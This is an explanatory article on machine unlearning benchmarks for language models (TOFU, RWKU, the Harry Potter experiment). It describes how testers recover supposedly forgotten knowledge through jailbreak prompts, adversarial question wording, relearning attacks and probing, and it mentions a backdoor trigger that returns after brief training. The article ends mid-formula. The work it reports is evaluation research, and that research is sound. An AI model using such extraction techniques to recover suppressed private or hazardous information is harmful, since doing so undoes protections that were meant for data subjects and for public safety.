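# Machine unlearning benchmarks with built-in baseline methods and relearning attacks

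## What unlearning is and how a benchmark tests for it

Machine unlearning techniques change a trained AI model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. Most current work concerns large language models, which learn from web-scale text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) and can reproduce some of that text. The term covers two aims. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes removal, which takes away the effect of particular training data on a model's parameters, from suppression, which makes particular content less likely to appear in the output.

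Researchers measure progress in unlearning with benchmarks, which are public packages of data, models, scoring code and reference methods. Three of the best known, TOFU, WMDP and MUSE, were released in 2024. Much of the debate since then has been about whether a model that scores well on them has lost the information or only stopped producing it.

### Why developers want it

Privacy law was the first motive for unlearning. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask an organisation to erase their personal data. Guidance from the French data protection regulator, CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), applies that right to training datasets and to any model that is not anonymous, which generally includes large language models. Because retraining is so expensive, a developer may in principle refuse a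 public figure who asks to be removed from a language model, but the developer of an insurance model that reveals how someone's claim was settled must in principle offer a remedy. Where retraining would be disproportionate, CNIL recommends filtering the system's output, which leaves the data in the model. It also warns developers that better unlearning techniques could oblige them to grant requests they can refuse today.

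Copyright is the second motive. Several newspapers have sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of their articles, as Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) recount in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*. The third is hazardous knowledge, because developers would like a model to lack what a person needs to build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. This case differs from the others because a dangerous capability may come from thousands of unremarkable documents that nobody can identify, whereas a newspaper can list its articles.

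### Exact and approximate unlearning

The straightforward way to remove data's influence from a model is to delete the data and retrain from scratch. Bogen and colleagues note that this is often prohibitively expensive for today's largest models, since it discards all the earlier training and many thousands of people might each request a deletion. A developer can batch requests and retrain once, but this is still expensive. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* that outside auditors usually cannot retrain at all, because they have no access to a company's training data.

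Retraining still defines success in unlearning. The full training data, D, consists of the forget set, F, whose influence should be removed, and the retain set, R, which is the rest. Training on D with a procedure A produces the target model, A(D), which holds the information to be forgotten. Training on R alone with the same procedure produces the retrained model, A(R). An unlearning method starts from the target model and tries to reach something equivalent to the retrained model without the computation that retraining requires.

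The method is exact if its result has the same probability distribution as A(R). The definition compares distributions because training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so two retraining runs on the same data give different weights. Xu and colleagues stress that matching a retrained model on a list of prompts is not enough to meet this standard.

Approximate unlearning relaxes the requirement, and the term covers methods of very different strength. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) calls a method certified if it comes with a proof that the result is statistically close to that of retraining. In one common form of the guarantee, borrowed from differential privacy, for any set of possible models, the probability that unlearning produces a model in the set is at most e^ε times the probability that retraining does, plus a small δ,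 and the same bound holds with unlearning and retraining swapped. Heuristic methods have no guarantee, and most methods for language models are heuristic, so the field relies heavily on tests.

Exact methods exist, but they constrain how a model is trained. SISA splits the training data into parts and saves checkpoints during training, so a deletion requires retraining only from a checkpoint saved before the deleted data was used. It can't be applied to a model already trained in the ordinary way. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built image classifiers with hand-designed features and fitted only the last layer to data, using ridge regression, whose solution depends on the data only through two sums. To delete a record, they subtract its terms from the sums, solve again, and recheck a few later choices that the deletion might change. Across 2,400 deletion requests, the results matched full retraining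 up to rounding error. But the classifier with hand-designed features got only 49% of images right on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Features from a large pretrained network raised accuracy to 98%, though the guarantee then no longer covered the data used to train that network.

### The parts of a benchmark

A benchmark for language models needs a forget set and usually a retain set, often in the form of questions and answers. It also needs a starting model that has been shown to hold the information in the forget set, because otherwise the test can't show that a method removed anything. Some benchmarks fine-tune a model on the forget set (fine-tuning is a short further round of training), and others use information that existing models already hold.

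The benchmark then scores both forgetting and utility. Forgetting scores measure how much of the forget set can still be detected in the model, for example through accuracy on its questions, the probability of the correct answers, or a statistical comparison with a retrained model. Utility scores measure how well the model still performs on the retain set and on general knowledge. The two scores need to be read together, because a model that outputs only gibberish has an excellent forgetting score. Some suites add recovery tests, which check whether the forgotten material can be brought back.

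The remaining part is a set of baseline methods, which the benchmark's makers supply with code and scores. Anyone with a new method can run it from the same starting model, on the same data, and compare its scores with the baselines'. Otherwise, researchers would choose and tune their own baselines. The baselines need not be good. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) describe the four in *TOFU* as weak and hoped they would prompt better ones. Crude baselines also help check the benchmark itself, because if one gets a top score, the scoring is probably too lenient.

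The target model and the retrained model are also reference points. Testing the target model confirms that the information was present before unlearning, and testing the retrained model shows how a model behaves when it is trained without the forget set. Benchmarks for hazardous knowledge usually lack a retrained model because nobody knows which documents to leave out of training.

### Gradient ascent, the simplest baseline

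Ordinary training lowers a loss. For a question q with answer a, made up of the tokens a₁, a₂ and so on, the loss is the average surprise at each token of the answer:

ℓ(q, a) = −(1/|a|) Σᵢ log P(aᵢ | q, a₁ … aᵢ₋₁)

Here |a| is the number of tokens and P is the probability that the model assigns. Training computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a small step the opposite way. Gradient ascent takes the average loss L(F) over the forget set and moves the weights with the gradient:

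w ← w + η ∇L(F)

where w stands for the weights and η for the step size. The correct answers become less likely with each step.

Suppose a model has learned that an invented person, Marta Velin, was born in Kotor, and that it answers "Kotor" with probability 0.9. To simplify the arithmetic, we treat the answer as one token whose probability depends on a single number z, with P = 1/(1 + e^−z). The gradient of the loss with respect to z is −(1 − P), so each step of gradient ascent lowers z by η(1 − P). With η = 5, the steps are as follows.

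| Step | Probability of "Kotor" | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.845 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.716 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.378 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.026 | 3.64 |
| 5 | 0.0002 | 8.48 |

The probability changes little at first, because the gradient is small while the model is confident, and then collapses. The formula has no built-in stopping point, since the loss grows without limit as the probability nears zero. In a real network, the weights behind "Kotor" also help produce many other answers, so the same steps disturb those too. *SoK*, a review of the field by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), reports that gradient ascent is very sensitive to its settings and can badly damage utility. The usual fix is to add the retain set. A method called gradient difference minimises −L(F) + L(R), which makes the forget-set answers less likely while preserving the retain-set answers. Another method, negative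 preference optimization (NPO), makes smaller updates against an answer as its probability falls.

The end point of unlearning also depends on the model's training history. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) proves that when two ridge regression models learn from the same data in different orders, gradient ascent makes their behaviour diverge exponentially fast. After enough steps, they cannot both be close to the same retrained model. The theorem concerns a linear model, which is far simpler than a language model, but it gives reason to doubt the intuition that gradient ascent reverses the steps of training.

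### Two readings of a low score

After step 4, the model gives "Kotor" a probability of under 3%, which would count as success on a forgetting score. The weights may no longer connect Velin with Kotor at all, or the connection may be intact and the model no longer states it when asked this question in this form. The second case is shallow forgetting, in which the model's ordinary answers suggest it has forgotten but the knowledge is still easy to recover.

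Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that no score based only on a model's outputs can show whether the model has lost information or still contains it without using it. For example, someone could take a model whose outputs look perfectly clean, add every feature of the original model to its hidden layer, and connect those features to the output with weights of zero. The outputs and any score based on them would stay the same, but the hidden layer would contain all the old information.

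Nobody would build such a network on purpose, so the proof shows only that the gap is possible. The same paper also reports the gap in a trained network, an image classifier with a planted backdoor. Poisoned training images had taught it to give an attacker's chosen label for images containing a trigger. Editing one layer, with only a tenth of the poisoned images identified, cut the trigger's success rate to between 1.5% and 7.8%, while retraining without that tenth left it at 76% to 100%. Judged by outputs, the edit was far better than retraining, but the trigger came back after one to ten training steps. In one version of the test, a single step on 120 clean and 8 poisoned images was enough. The same step left the trigger's success rate near zero in a clean model, so it is hard to argue that the step had simply taught the trigger afresh.

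The opposite mistake is also possible. If the retain set mentions that Velin's brother grew up in Kotor, a retrained model may guess her birthplace correctly without ever having seen it. Bogen and colleagues similarly note that a model may generate a particular telephone number from what it has learned about numbers in general, even after developers have removed every document that contains it. A recovery test should therefore use a retrained model's score as its standard, where such a model exists, and that score is seldom zero.

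### Recovery tests and the access they need

Recovery tests require different levels of access to the model. Some require only a chat window. Relearning requires access to further training, which some companies sell through an interface without giving customers the weights. Other tests require the weights themselves.

| Test | What the tester does | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | Asks for the same fact in other words | Questions only |
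| Adversarial prompts | Searches for wording that draws the answer out | Questions only, though some versions use the weights |
| Relearning attack | Fine-tunes the model briefly, then asks again | Fine-tuning through an interface, or the weights |
| Probing | Trains a small classifier on internal activations | The weights |
| Quantization | Stores the weights at lower precision, then asks again | The weights |

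**Rephrasing and adversarial prompts.** An unlearning method may change a model's response to one wording and little else. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a controlled Microsoft Research study in which standard tests could suggest that a model had forgotten specific information, even though changed questions and strategic prompts could still recover it. The information was recovered in up to 84.3% of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026). That figure is the top of the range, so it is weak evidence of the typical rate.

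Testers can automate the search for prompts. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), one language model writes and refines the attacks. A second model that has learned the true answers scores how much the unlearned model leaks. If the search is hard enough, some attacks can make a model produce a string it never learned. Xu and colleagues therefore ask for negative controls, in which the tester runs the same attack on material that was never in the training data.

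A probe tests a model's internal activations instead of its answers. If a simple classifier can pick out "Kotor" from the activations while the model processes a question about Velin, the information may still be there. But a probe can also succeed on a model that never saw the forget set, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues retrain several models from different random seeds and compare probe scores layer by layer. A score well above the retrained models' range suggests that the model still holds hidden data, while a score well below it means the method has erased more than retraining would.

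A benchmark can test whether unlearning survives quantization. Operators quantize a model to save memory by rounding its weights, often to 4 bits each, which allows only sixteen distinct values. Unlearning often moves weights very slightly, so rounding can erase the change. For example, if unlearning shifts a weight from 0.412 to 0.405 and the available values lie 0.1 apart, both round to 0.4. An outsider needs the weights to run this test, but a company could also accidentally undo its own unlearning by serving a quantized copy.

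**Relearning.** Fine-tuning an unlearned model on the forget set brings the answers back because it teaches them again, so more informative tests withhold the answers. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) fine-tunes the unlearned model for two passes over paragraphs about the forgotten concept, excluding direct answers to the test questions, and treats any recovery as a sign that the knowledge was suppressed rather than removed. An attack that uses only public or loosely related text is called benign relearning. Relearning tends to be a harsher test than attacks through prompts, and *UnlearningSoup* (2026) reports that it was substantially more aggressive on TOFU.

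Which of these tests matter depends on who has access to the model and why the data had to be removed. Outsiders can run only the first two if a company offers just a chat service, but they can run all five once it publishes the weights. Ren and colleagues suggest that data protection law may require real removal, while suppression may be enough for harmful knowledge. Suppression in that case is safe only while the weights stay private, because anyone who has them could fine-tune the model to recover the knowledge.

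Even a full set of recovery tests rarely gives a clear pass or fail. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) compares unlearned models that started from about 40% accuracy on WMDP's questions about hazardous knowledge, so an ordinary forgetting score would have ranked them equal. The experimenters then fine-tuned the models briefly on the hazardous subject and, separately, pushed their internal activations towards it with increasing force. Every method failed to prevent recovery when pushed hard enough, but some models recovered more slowly than others. The paper claims only that its own method makes the knowledge harder to recover, not that it deletes it.

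## Who's Harry Potter and RWKU: removing what pretraining taught

In October 2023, Microsoft researchers Eldan and Russinovich tried to make the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, which Meta had released openly, forget the Harry Potter books. In *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), they reported that about one GPU-hour of fine-tuning was enough, compared with more than 184,000 GPU-hours for pretraining. They published the fine-tuned weights and invited others to look for traces of the books, which made the model an early subject for recovery tests.

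### Training on generic continuations

Eldan and Russinovich thought gradient ascent was unpromising for two reasons. First, most words in a novel have little to do with its plot, so penalising the model for completing "Hello. My name is" with "Harry" damages its ability to predict how people introduce themselves. Second, a model that learns not to name Ron as Harry's best friend will name Hermione instead. They therefore trained the model towards the generic prediction, which is the next token that a model not trained on the books would have chosen.

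They had no such model, so they approximated its predictions in two ways. The first used a reinforced model, a copy of Llama 2 with extra training on the books and on synthetic discussions of them. A language model gives every candidate token a raw score, called a logit, before converting the scores into probabilities. Tokens whose logits rise with the extra training probably belong to the books, so the formula marks them down:

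v_generic = v_baseline − α · ReLU(v_reinforced − v_baseline)

Each v is a list of logits, ReLU turns negative differences into zero, and Eldan and Russinovich set α to 5. Suppose Llama 2 gives "Ron" a logit of 10 and "Sarah" 7, and the reinforced model gives them 11 and 6.5. The generic logit for "Ron" is 10 − 5 × 1 = 5, which is below "Sarah" at 7. If the extra training raises the logit for "Ron" by only 0.2, its generic logit is 9, which is still above "Sarah". This happens when a prompt already mentions Harry Potter, because Llama 2 is then almost certain of the answer and further training raises the logit very little.

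The second method, a dictionary of replacements, covers those cases. Eldan and Russinovich used GPT-4 to find about 1,500 distinctive expressions in passages from the books and propose replacements, such as "Mystic Academy" for "Hogwarts" and "Skyball" for "Quidditch". They ran Llama 2 on the translated text, recorded its predictions, and lowered the scores of any tokens that the reinforced model favoured. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 on the original text for roughly 150 steps, with these predictions as the targets. Llama 2 thus learned to continue a passage about Harry as if it were about somebody called Jon. Using the reinforced model alone failed on basic prompts, while using the dictionary alone could match the final forgetting score only by reducing general ability more.

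The main measure in Who's Harry Potter, familiarity, used 300 prompts based on passages from the books. GPT-4 graded each completion, giving a full point for a detail unique to Harry Potter and a fifth of a point for a typical theme, such as wizards, that the prompt had not hinted at. The average fell from 0.290 to 0.007 after unlearning. On a smaller set of prompts, the probability of book-specific next tokens fell from 0.244 to 0.006. General ability declined little, with accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, falling from 0.577 to 0.557.

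Eldan and Russinovich concluded that they could "effectively erase the model's ability to generate or recall Harry Potter-related content". They also disclosed leaks, such as the model still listing Hogwarts among famous fictional schools and supplying "Mudblood" as the wizarding insult. They judged that none of the leaks required having read the books, but warned that their prompts might miss what an adversary could extract.

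### What outsiders recovered

Shostack (2024), in *The Boy Who Survived*, found traces within ten queries. Two replies named Harry Potter, and one of them explained "muggle" as a term from the series "by Terry Pratchett". Ten queries are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show that the claim was too broad. The wrong author was typical of the model's answers. *The Frontier of Data Erasure* (2024) quotes replies in which the model credits the series to Michael Morpurgo and *Chamber of Secrets* to Chris Moriarty. Training a model to give plausible substitutes can evidently teach it to make things up.

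Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) examined the same model much more thoroughly in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*. They first repeated the familiarity measurement and got about 0.09, 77% below Llama 2's score, whereas Eldan and Russinovich's figures imply a fall of about 98%. Grading may explain some of the difference, since Eldan and Russinovich had found GPT-4 inaccurate at grading and checked their final model's completions by hand.

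**Other languages.** When Lynch and colleagues translated the prompts into Spanish and Russian, familiarity dropped sharply for both models, and the unlearned one stayed below Llama 2. This suggests that the forgetting carried over between languages, although Llama 2 did too poorly in them for the comparison to be conclusive. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that plain questions in Russian easily elicited Harry Potter facts, including the correct author. The results are compatible, because naming the author of a famous series requires much less knowledge than continuing a scene from it.

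Jailbreak prompts are designed to get a model to bypass its restrictions. One stated that the model knew everything about Harry Potter, and another was written as if by a user whose grandmother used to read the books aloud. With these prompts, familiarity rose modestly, both in absolute terms and relative to Llama 2.

Putting the opening lines of the first book or a short summary of the series in the prompt also raised familiarity on both measures. Lynch and colleagues tried to keep the summaries free of answers to the test prompts.

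**Relearning.** They fine-tuned both the unlearned model and Llama 2 on 800 and then 8,000 sentences from the first three books, about 1% and 10% of the whole series. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and suits an attacker with little computing power. After 8,000 sentences, the unlearned model came close to Llama 2's original score, though Llama 2 still scored higher after the same training. Some of the gain presumably came from new learning, since the attack used text from the books. Later experimenters brought back Harry Potter passages using only loosely related text.

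The most damaging result came from trivia questions, without any attack. Lynch and colleagues wrote 1,239 of them with GPT-4's help. When the models chose between two answers, most of the gap between the unlearned model and Llama 2 disappeared, and when they wrote short answers, the unlearned model did better. Lynch and colleagues argue that the familiarity score overstated the method's success, because a high score requires continuing a passage with Harry Potter vocabulary, which the training had suppressed, while a two-choice question needs only "A" or "B". *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (2024) also found that the model could still answer multiple-choice questions about the books. Vocabulary can't explain the short-answer result, though, since a correct reply about Harry's owl has to contain "Hedwig". The training seems to have changed how the model continues a story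 more than how it answers questions, though the invented authors show that some answers changed too.

Linear probes identified the right answers to easy trivia questions as accurately in the unlearned model as in Llama 2, with a small gap on hard questions. This is good evidence that the two models were internally similar, but weaker evidence of how much information about the books either contained. The wrong options in the easy questions were less plausible, and there was no model without information about Harry Potter to show how accurate guessing alone would be.

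**Prompting and side effects.** The other two tests compared unlearning with prompting and checked for side effects, rather than trying to recover the removed knowledge. Unlearning lowered Llama 2's familiarity with Harry Potter more than telling the model to act as if it knew nothing about the subject. But as a side effect, it also lowered familiarity with four of five related subjects, including English mythology and the production of the Harry Potter films, even though much of the targeted knowledge remained.

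The weakness also appears in models other than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. To and Le (2025), in *Harry Potter is Still Here!*, applied the method to four models and searched automatically for strings of tokens that would make each one leak when added to a question. The share of prompts that produced a Harry Potter reference rose from 15.5% to 53.4% on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, and from 22.7% to 67.3% on Llama 3.1. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 it rose only from zero to 8.4%. These figures probably overstate what the models remembered, because the search steered them towards the subject by favouring strings that made them begin their replies with a phrase about a famous wizard called Harry Potter. To and Le report no result for the same attack on a model that had never seen the books.

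### RWKU puts adversarial questions in the benchmark

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) made adversarial questions a standard part of their unlearning benchmark, *RWKU* (Real-World Knowledge Unlearning). They compare it with three earlier evaluations, Who's Harry Potter, TOFU and WMDP, and list no adversarial questions in any of them. RWKU's unlearning targets are 200 famous people with heavily viewed Wikipedia pages, such as Stephen King.

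RWKU gives each method only the person's name, a brief description and the model. Jin and colleagues leave out a forget corpus (text to train the forgetting on) because supplying private or copyrighted text could leak it again, and because nobody can find every document from which a model learned about Stephen King. Most methods need some text, so the researchers have the model write descriptions of the person and then unlearn them. On Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, gradient ascent on these descriptions cut the overall forget score from 51.8 to 21.6, while the same method on Wikipedia text cut it only to 42.2. Jin and colleagues suggest that the model's own text is closer to what it has memorized and contains less irrelevant material.

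The benchmark has three levels of test item: 3,268 sentences with a blank to fill, 2,879 plain questions and 6,984 adversarial questions. GPT-4 wrote them from Wikipedia pages, and Jin and colleagues kept those that Llama 3 could answer. There are nine types of adversarial question:

- Three apply pressure, with a command before the question, an encouraging phrase after it ("Sure, here is the answer"), or a role for the model to play, such as a historian.
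- Three add information, in the form of answer options, background about the person, or another question about them with its answer.
- Three change the question, by using synonyms, switching to another language, or reversing it so that the answer is the person's name.

Another 11,379 items cover neighbouring facts that the model should keep. For instance, a model that has unlearned Stephen King should no longer be able to give the author of *The Shining*, but should still be able to give the actor who plays Jack Torrance in the film.

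RWKU includes six baseline methods. In-context unlearning instructs the model to behave as if it had forgotten the person, and representation engineering shifts the model's activations while it runs. The other four methods train the weights, all of which are trainable in the results given here. Gradient ascent and NPO make the model's descriptions of the person less likely, direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it to prefer false descriptions, and rejection tuning trains it to reply that it does not know. The table gives results for all six methods on Llama 3, averaged over 100 people forgotten one at a time. The scores measure how much of the reference answer appears in the model's output, so lower is better in the first three columns and higher is better in the last.

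| Method | Blanks | Plain questions | Adversarial questions | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 85.9 | 76.4 | 77.7 | 90.7 |
| In-context unlearning | 26.2 | 1.9 | 10.3 | 55.7 |
| Representation engineering | 29.8 | 33.6 | 37.8 | 42.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 39.1 | 31.6 | 46.7 | 79.0 |
| DPO | 46.3 | 38.5 | 41.6 | 55.2 |
| NPO | 33.4 | 21.0 | 24.8 | 72.6 |
| Rejection tuning | 72.7 | 13.4 | 22.8 | 67.4 |

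Every method performed worse on adversarial questions than on plain ones. The gap was 15 points for gradient ascent and about 4 for NPO, compared with 1.3 before unlearning. Commands, encouraging phrases, answer options and reversed questions drew out the most knowledge. Adversarial scores still stayed far below the original 77.7, so the questions recovered only part of what the model had known.

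The gap is also an imperfect measure of recovery, because the adversarial items are different questions and some are easier. Phi-3 scored 8.4 points higher on them before any unlearning. After gradient ascent its gap was 12 points, so most of the gap predated unlearning.

The blanks were more revealing for rejection tuning, which trains on questions. The model's score on plain questions fell from 76.4 to 13.4, but its score on the blanks fell only from 85.9 to 72.7. The Harry Potter model showed the opposite pattern. Eldan and Russinovich trained it on running text, and it stopped continuing the story but still answered trivia. In both cases the forgetting was strongest in the format used for training, and an ordinary change of format exposed what the model still knew.

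In-context unlearning had the lowest forget scores on Llama 3, although it leaves the weights unchanged and so removes nothing. Its score on RWKU's adversarial questions was only 10.3, so those questions can reveal failed suppression but can't confirm removal. The benchmark also includes membership inference tests, which use a model's loss on a text to infer whether the text was in its training data. Most of the methods trained on the model's own descriptions did badly on these. But RWKU doesn't include relearning attacks or probing of activations, the two tests best suited to detecting a method that leaves the weights intact.

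### One deep examination or a shared test

Lynch and colleagues could choose their tests after seeing how the method worked. They suspected that the familiarity measure favored it, so they wrote trivia questions to check, and found the largest discrepancy on those questions. They also had the weights, so they could fine-tune the model and examine its internals. But they studied only one model, so their results don't show how its unlearning method compares with NPO or gradient ascent, and anyone with a newer method would have to repeat the work.

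RWKU gives every method the same questions, so a gap of 15 points for one method can be compared with a gap of 4 for another. But the questions are public and fixed, so developers can tune a method until it passes them. The adversarial part is also useful only when researchers run it, and practice varies. *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) tracks all three levels at every pass through the training data. *Machine Unlearning for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also reports all three, for models that fill in masked text instead of writing from left to right, and *Confess What You Know* (2026) does so for the first ten people on the list.

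*RepSelect* (2026) uses the same ten people but leaves out the adversarial questions. It trains on 801 of the benchmark's passages about them, adds a relearning attack that uses half of those passages, and reports robustness only on the fill-in-the-blank questions. The relearning attack is arguably a harder test than the adversarial questions, but the results can no longer be compared with those of other RWKU users, even though the benchmark supplies a common set of tests.

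### No model to compare with

Neither evaluation includes a retrained model. Retraining would be expensive, and it isn't clear which documents to leave out of pretraining. Qiu and colleagues ask whether unlearning the Harry Potter series should also remove what a model learned from fan wikis and blogs. If the target is only the books, a retrained Llama 2 would still learn about Hogwarts from reviews and news stories, so the leaks that Eldan and Russinovich found would be correct behaviour. They count as failures only if the target is everything about Harry Potter. Eldan and Russinovich's published claim covered all "Harry Potter-related content", and the outside tests refute it. None of these tests show whether the model resembles a Llama 2 trained without the books.

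RWKU avoids part of the problem by naming a person instead of a set of documents, but nobody knows what a model that had never met the name would score. Such a model might still guess some answers, such as "author" for the sample item "Stephen Edwin King (born September 21, 1947) is an American ___". We therefore can't tell whether NPO's 21.0 on plain questions is too high, about right or too low. It is also uncertain how much a model knew before unlearning. Qiu and colleagues caution that checking whether a model holds a fact is difficult and may affect a benchmark's reliability. Jin and colleagues filtered RWKU's questions with Llama 3, and Phi-3 scored only 47.4 on the plain ones before unlearning, so many of the items test knowledge that Phi-3 never showed.

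One remedy is to use a different model as the reference. To and Le compared their unlearned models with a language model whose training data did not include the books, but two separately built models differ in many ways besides Harry Potter. Another remedy is to teach the model the material first, in a separate step. Eldan and Russinovich also tried their method on Phi-1.5, a small model trained on synthetic data, after adding the books to its training. Phi-1.5 without the books would have been close to a true reference, but they presented only the Llama results because the two sets of results were similar. The MUSE benchmark later used the Harry Potter books as one of its forget sets. However, facts learned in a short round of fine-tuning may be easier to remove than facts repeated across a pretraining corpus. *Machine Unlearning for Masked Diffusion Language Models* rejects teaching the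 material first for RWKU because the benchmark is meant to test knowledge from pretraining.

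## TOFU: invented authors and a retrained reference model

TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, supplies the reference model that the Harry Potter and RWKU evaluations lack. Maini and colleagues fine-tuned a model on invented facts, which no existing model could have learned in pretraining. To get the retrained reference model, they repeated that short round of fine-tuning without the forget set.

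### The data

The dataset describes 200 fictitious authors with 20 question-answer pairs each, all written by GPT-4. In a first trial with a generic prompt, most of the authors were born between 1970 and 1980, and their book titles often contained words like "echoes" and "whispers". Maini and colleagues therefore specified details such as birthplace, birth year, genre and the parents' occupations in the prompt, to make the facts less dependent on GPT-4's default choices.

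TOFU has three forget sets, which contain 2 authors (40 questions, 1% of the data), 10 authors (200 questions, 5%) and 20 authors (400 questions, 10%). For each one, the remaining authors form the retain set.

The target models are Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and the smaller Phi-1.5, each fine-tuned for five epochs (passes over the data). Maini and colleagues used ROUGE-L recall to check what the models had learned. It measures how much of the reference answer's wording appears, in order, in the model's answer. Fine-tuning raised Llama 2's score from 0.36 to 0.98 and Phi-1.5's from 0.44 to 0.87. The starting scores are well above zero because a model can match some of the wording without any training on the author in question.

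All the target knowledge in TOFU comes from brief fine-tuning, and every method receives the exact forget and retain sets, which a real developer would have to find. Maini and colleagues accepted these limitations in exchange for control. They had in mind a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article, for whom a deletion request is more realistic than for a celebrity.

### The truth ratio

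A model may stop giving an answer word for word and still favour it over wrong ones. The truth ratio is designed to catch this. For a question q, it compares several false answers with a paraphrase of the true one:

R = [average over false answers f of P(f | q)^(1/|f|)] / P(t | q)^(1/|t|)

Here t is the paraphrased true answer, P is the probability the model gives to a whole answer, and |t| and |f| are lengths in tokens. Taking the root corrects for length. For example, a nine-token answer with probability 0.134 gets 0.8, the geometric mean of its token probabilities. The formula uses a paraphrase because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact wording in the training data.

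One question is about the genre Carmen Montenegro mainly writes in. The paraphrased answer is "Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Historical Fiction". GPT-4 wrote five false answers per question, and one of the five here replaces the genre with "Romance". Suppose the target model gives the true paraphrase a length-corrected probability of 0.8 and the false answers 0.5, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3. The false answers average 0.4, so R = 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. If unlearning lowers the true paraphrase to 0.5 and the false answers average 0.45, R rises to 0.9, and the true paraphrase is only slightly more probable than the average false answer.

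The right value of R is the retrained model's value, which needn't be 1. *Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports an average R of 0.49 on the 5% forget set for Llama 2 before unlearning and 0.66 for the retrained model.

### Forget quality and model utility

TOFU's forgetting score, called forget quality, compares the whole spread of truth ratios instead of the average. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test plots, for each model, the share of questions with a truth ratio below each possible value, and takes D, the largest vertical gap between the two curves. Forget quality is the test's p-value, which is roughly the probability of seeing a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. When both models answer the same N questions, the formula that Maini and colleagues give reduces to

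p ≈ 2 · exp(−N · D²)

A high p-value means the test detects no clear difference between the unlearned model and the retrained one, and Maini and colleagues use the customary threshold of 0.05. The test worked as intended on models whose training history they knew. Comparing two models trained without the data gave p-values between 0.77 and 0.99, while comparing the target model with the retrained one on the 10% set gave about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹.

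Forget quality depends heavily on the number of questions. A gap of 0.2 gives a p-value of about 0.40 on the 1% set, 0.0007 on the 5% set and 0.0000002 on the 10% set. Scores therefore can't be compared across the three sets, and a pass on the 40 questions in the 1% set is weak evidence that two models are alike.

TOFU's model utility score combines nine numbers: answer probability, ROUGE and a rescaled truth ratio, each measured on questions about the retained authors, real authors and general world facts. The score is the harmonic mean of these numbers, which drops sharply if even one of them is very low. If eight are 0.6 and the ninth is 0.05, the ordinary average is 0.54, but the harmonic mean is 0.27. The practical ceiling is well below 1, since the target and retrained versions of Llama 2 both score 0.62 in Fan and colleagues' runs.

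### Four baselines, none of them effective

Gradient ascent and gradient difference are the first two of TOFU's baselines. The third, KL minimization, also raises the loss on the forget set, but it protects the retain set by keeping the model's predictions there close to the target model's:

−L(F) + average over R of KL(target model's predictions ‖ current model's predictions)

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when two sets of predictions are identical and grows as they differ more. The fourth baseline, preference optimization, trains the model to refuse by pairing each forget-set question with one of 100 variants of "I don't know". It minimises L(R) + L(F_idk), where F_idk is the forget set with those replies as its answers. Each method that uses the retain set uses only as many retain examples as forget examples, because TOFU requires the computation for unlearning to grow in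 proportion to the forget set.

On the 1% set, the methods maintained utility but failed to forget. Forget quality for Llama 2 never rose above 0.01, and in a separate run with Phi-1.5, no method exceeded 0.05 even when training was doubled to ten epochs. By the formula above, a p-value below 0.05 on 40 questions means the two curves were at least 0.3 apart at some point.

Some checkpoints reached high forget quality on the larger sets, but by then the models were unusable. After two epochs of KL minimization, Llama 2 answered a question about one author's plans with a phrase ending "running running running". When Llama 2 unlearned 5% of the data with gradient difference, its answers about retained authors also got much worse, those about real authors less so, and those about world facts hardly at all.

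Maini and colleagues concluded that "none of the baselines we consider show effective unlearning". They also disclosed a flaw in forget quality. A model that produces random words may assign about equal probability to true and false answers and so pass the test.

### NPO, SimNPO and the claims of success

The claims of success came with negative preference optimization (NPO), introduced in 2024. NPO keeps a copy of the target model and compares the current probability of a forget-set answer, P_now, with its probability before unlearning, P_start:

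loss = (2/β) · log(1 + (P_now / P_start)^β)

The loss approaches a floor of zero as the answer becomes less likely, whereas the gradient ascent loss has no floor. Its gradient is the gradient ascent gradient multiplied by a weight, 2r^β / (1 + r^β), where r is P_now / P_start. With β at 0.1, the weight is 1 at the start, 0.40 once the answer is a million times less likely, and 0.02 once it is 10²⁰ times less likely. A 50-token answer becomes 10²⁰ times less likely when each token becomes about 2.5 times less likely. Fan and colleagues add the ordinary training loss on the retain set.

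They argue that the comparison with the target model focuses unlearning on the wrong examples. NPO unlearns long answers faster than short ones, and on the 5% set its forget quality was 0.81 for the longer half of the answers but 0.58 for the shorter half. They also trained the starting model on only half of the forget set and then unlearned all of it. NPO scored 0.00 on the memorised half, the only half that needed unlearning, and 0.47 on the half the model had never seen.

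Their alternative, SimNPO, drops the reference copy and divides by the length of the answer, |a|:

loss = (2/β) · log(1 + P_now^(β/|a|))

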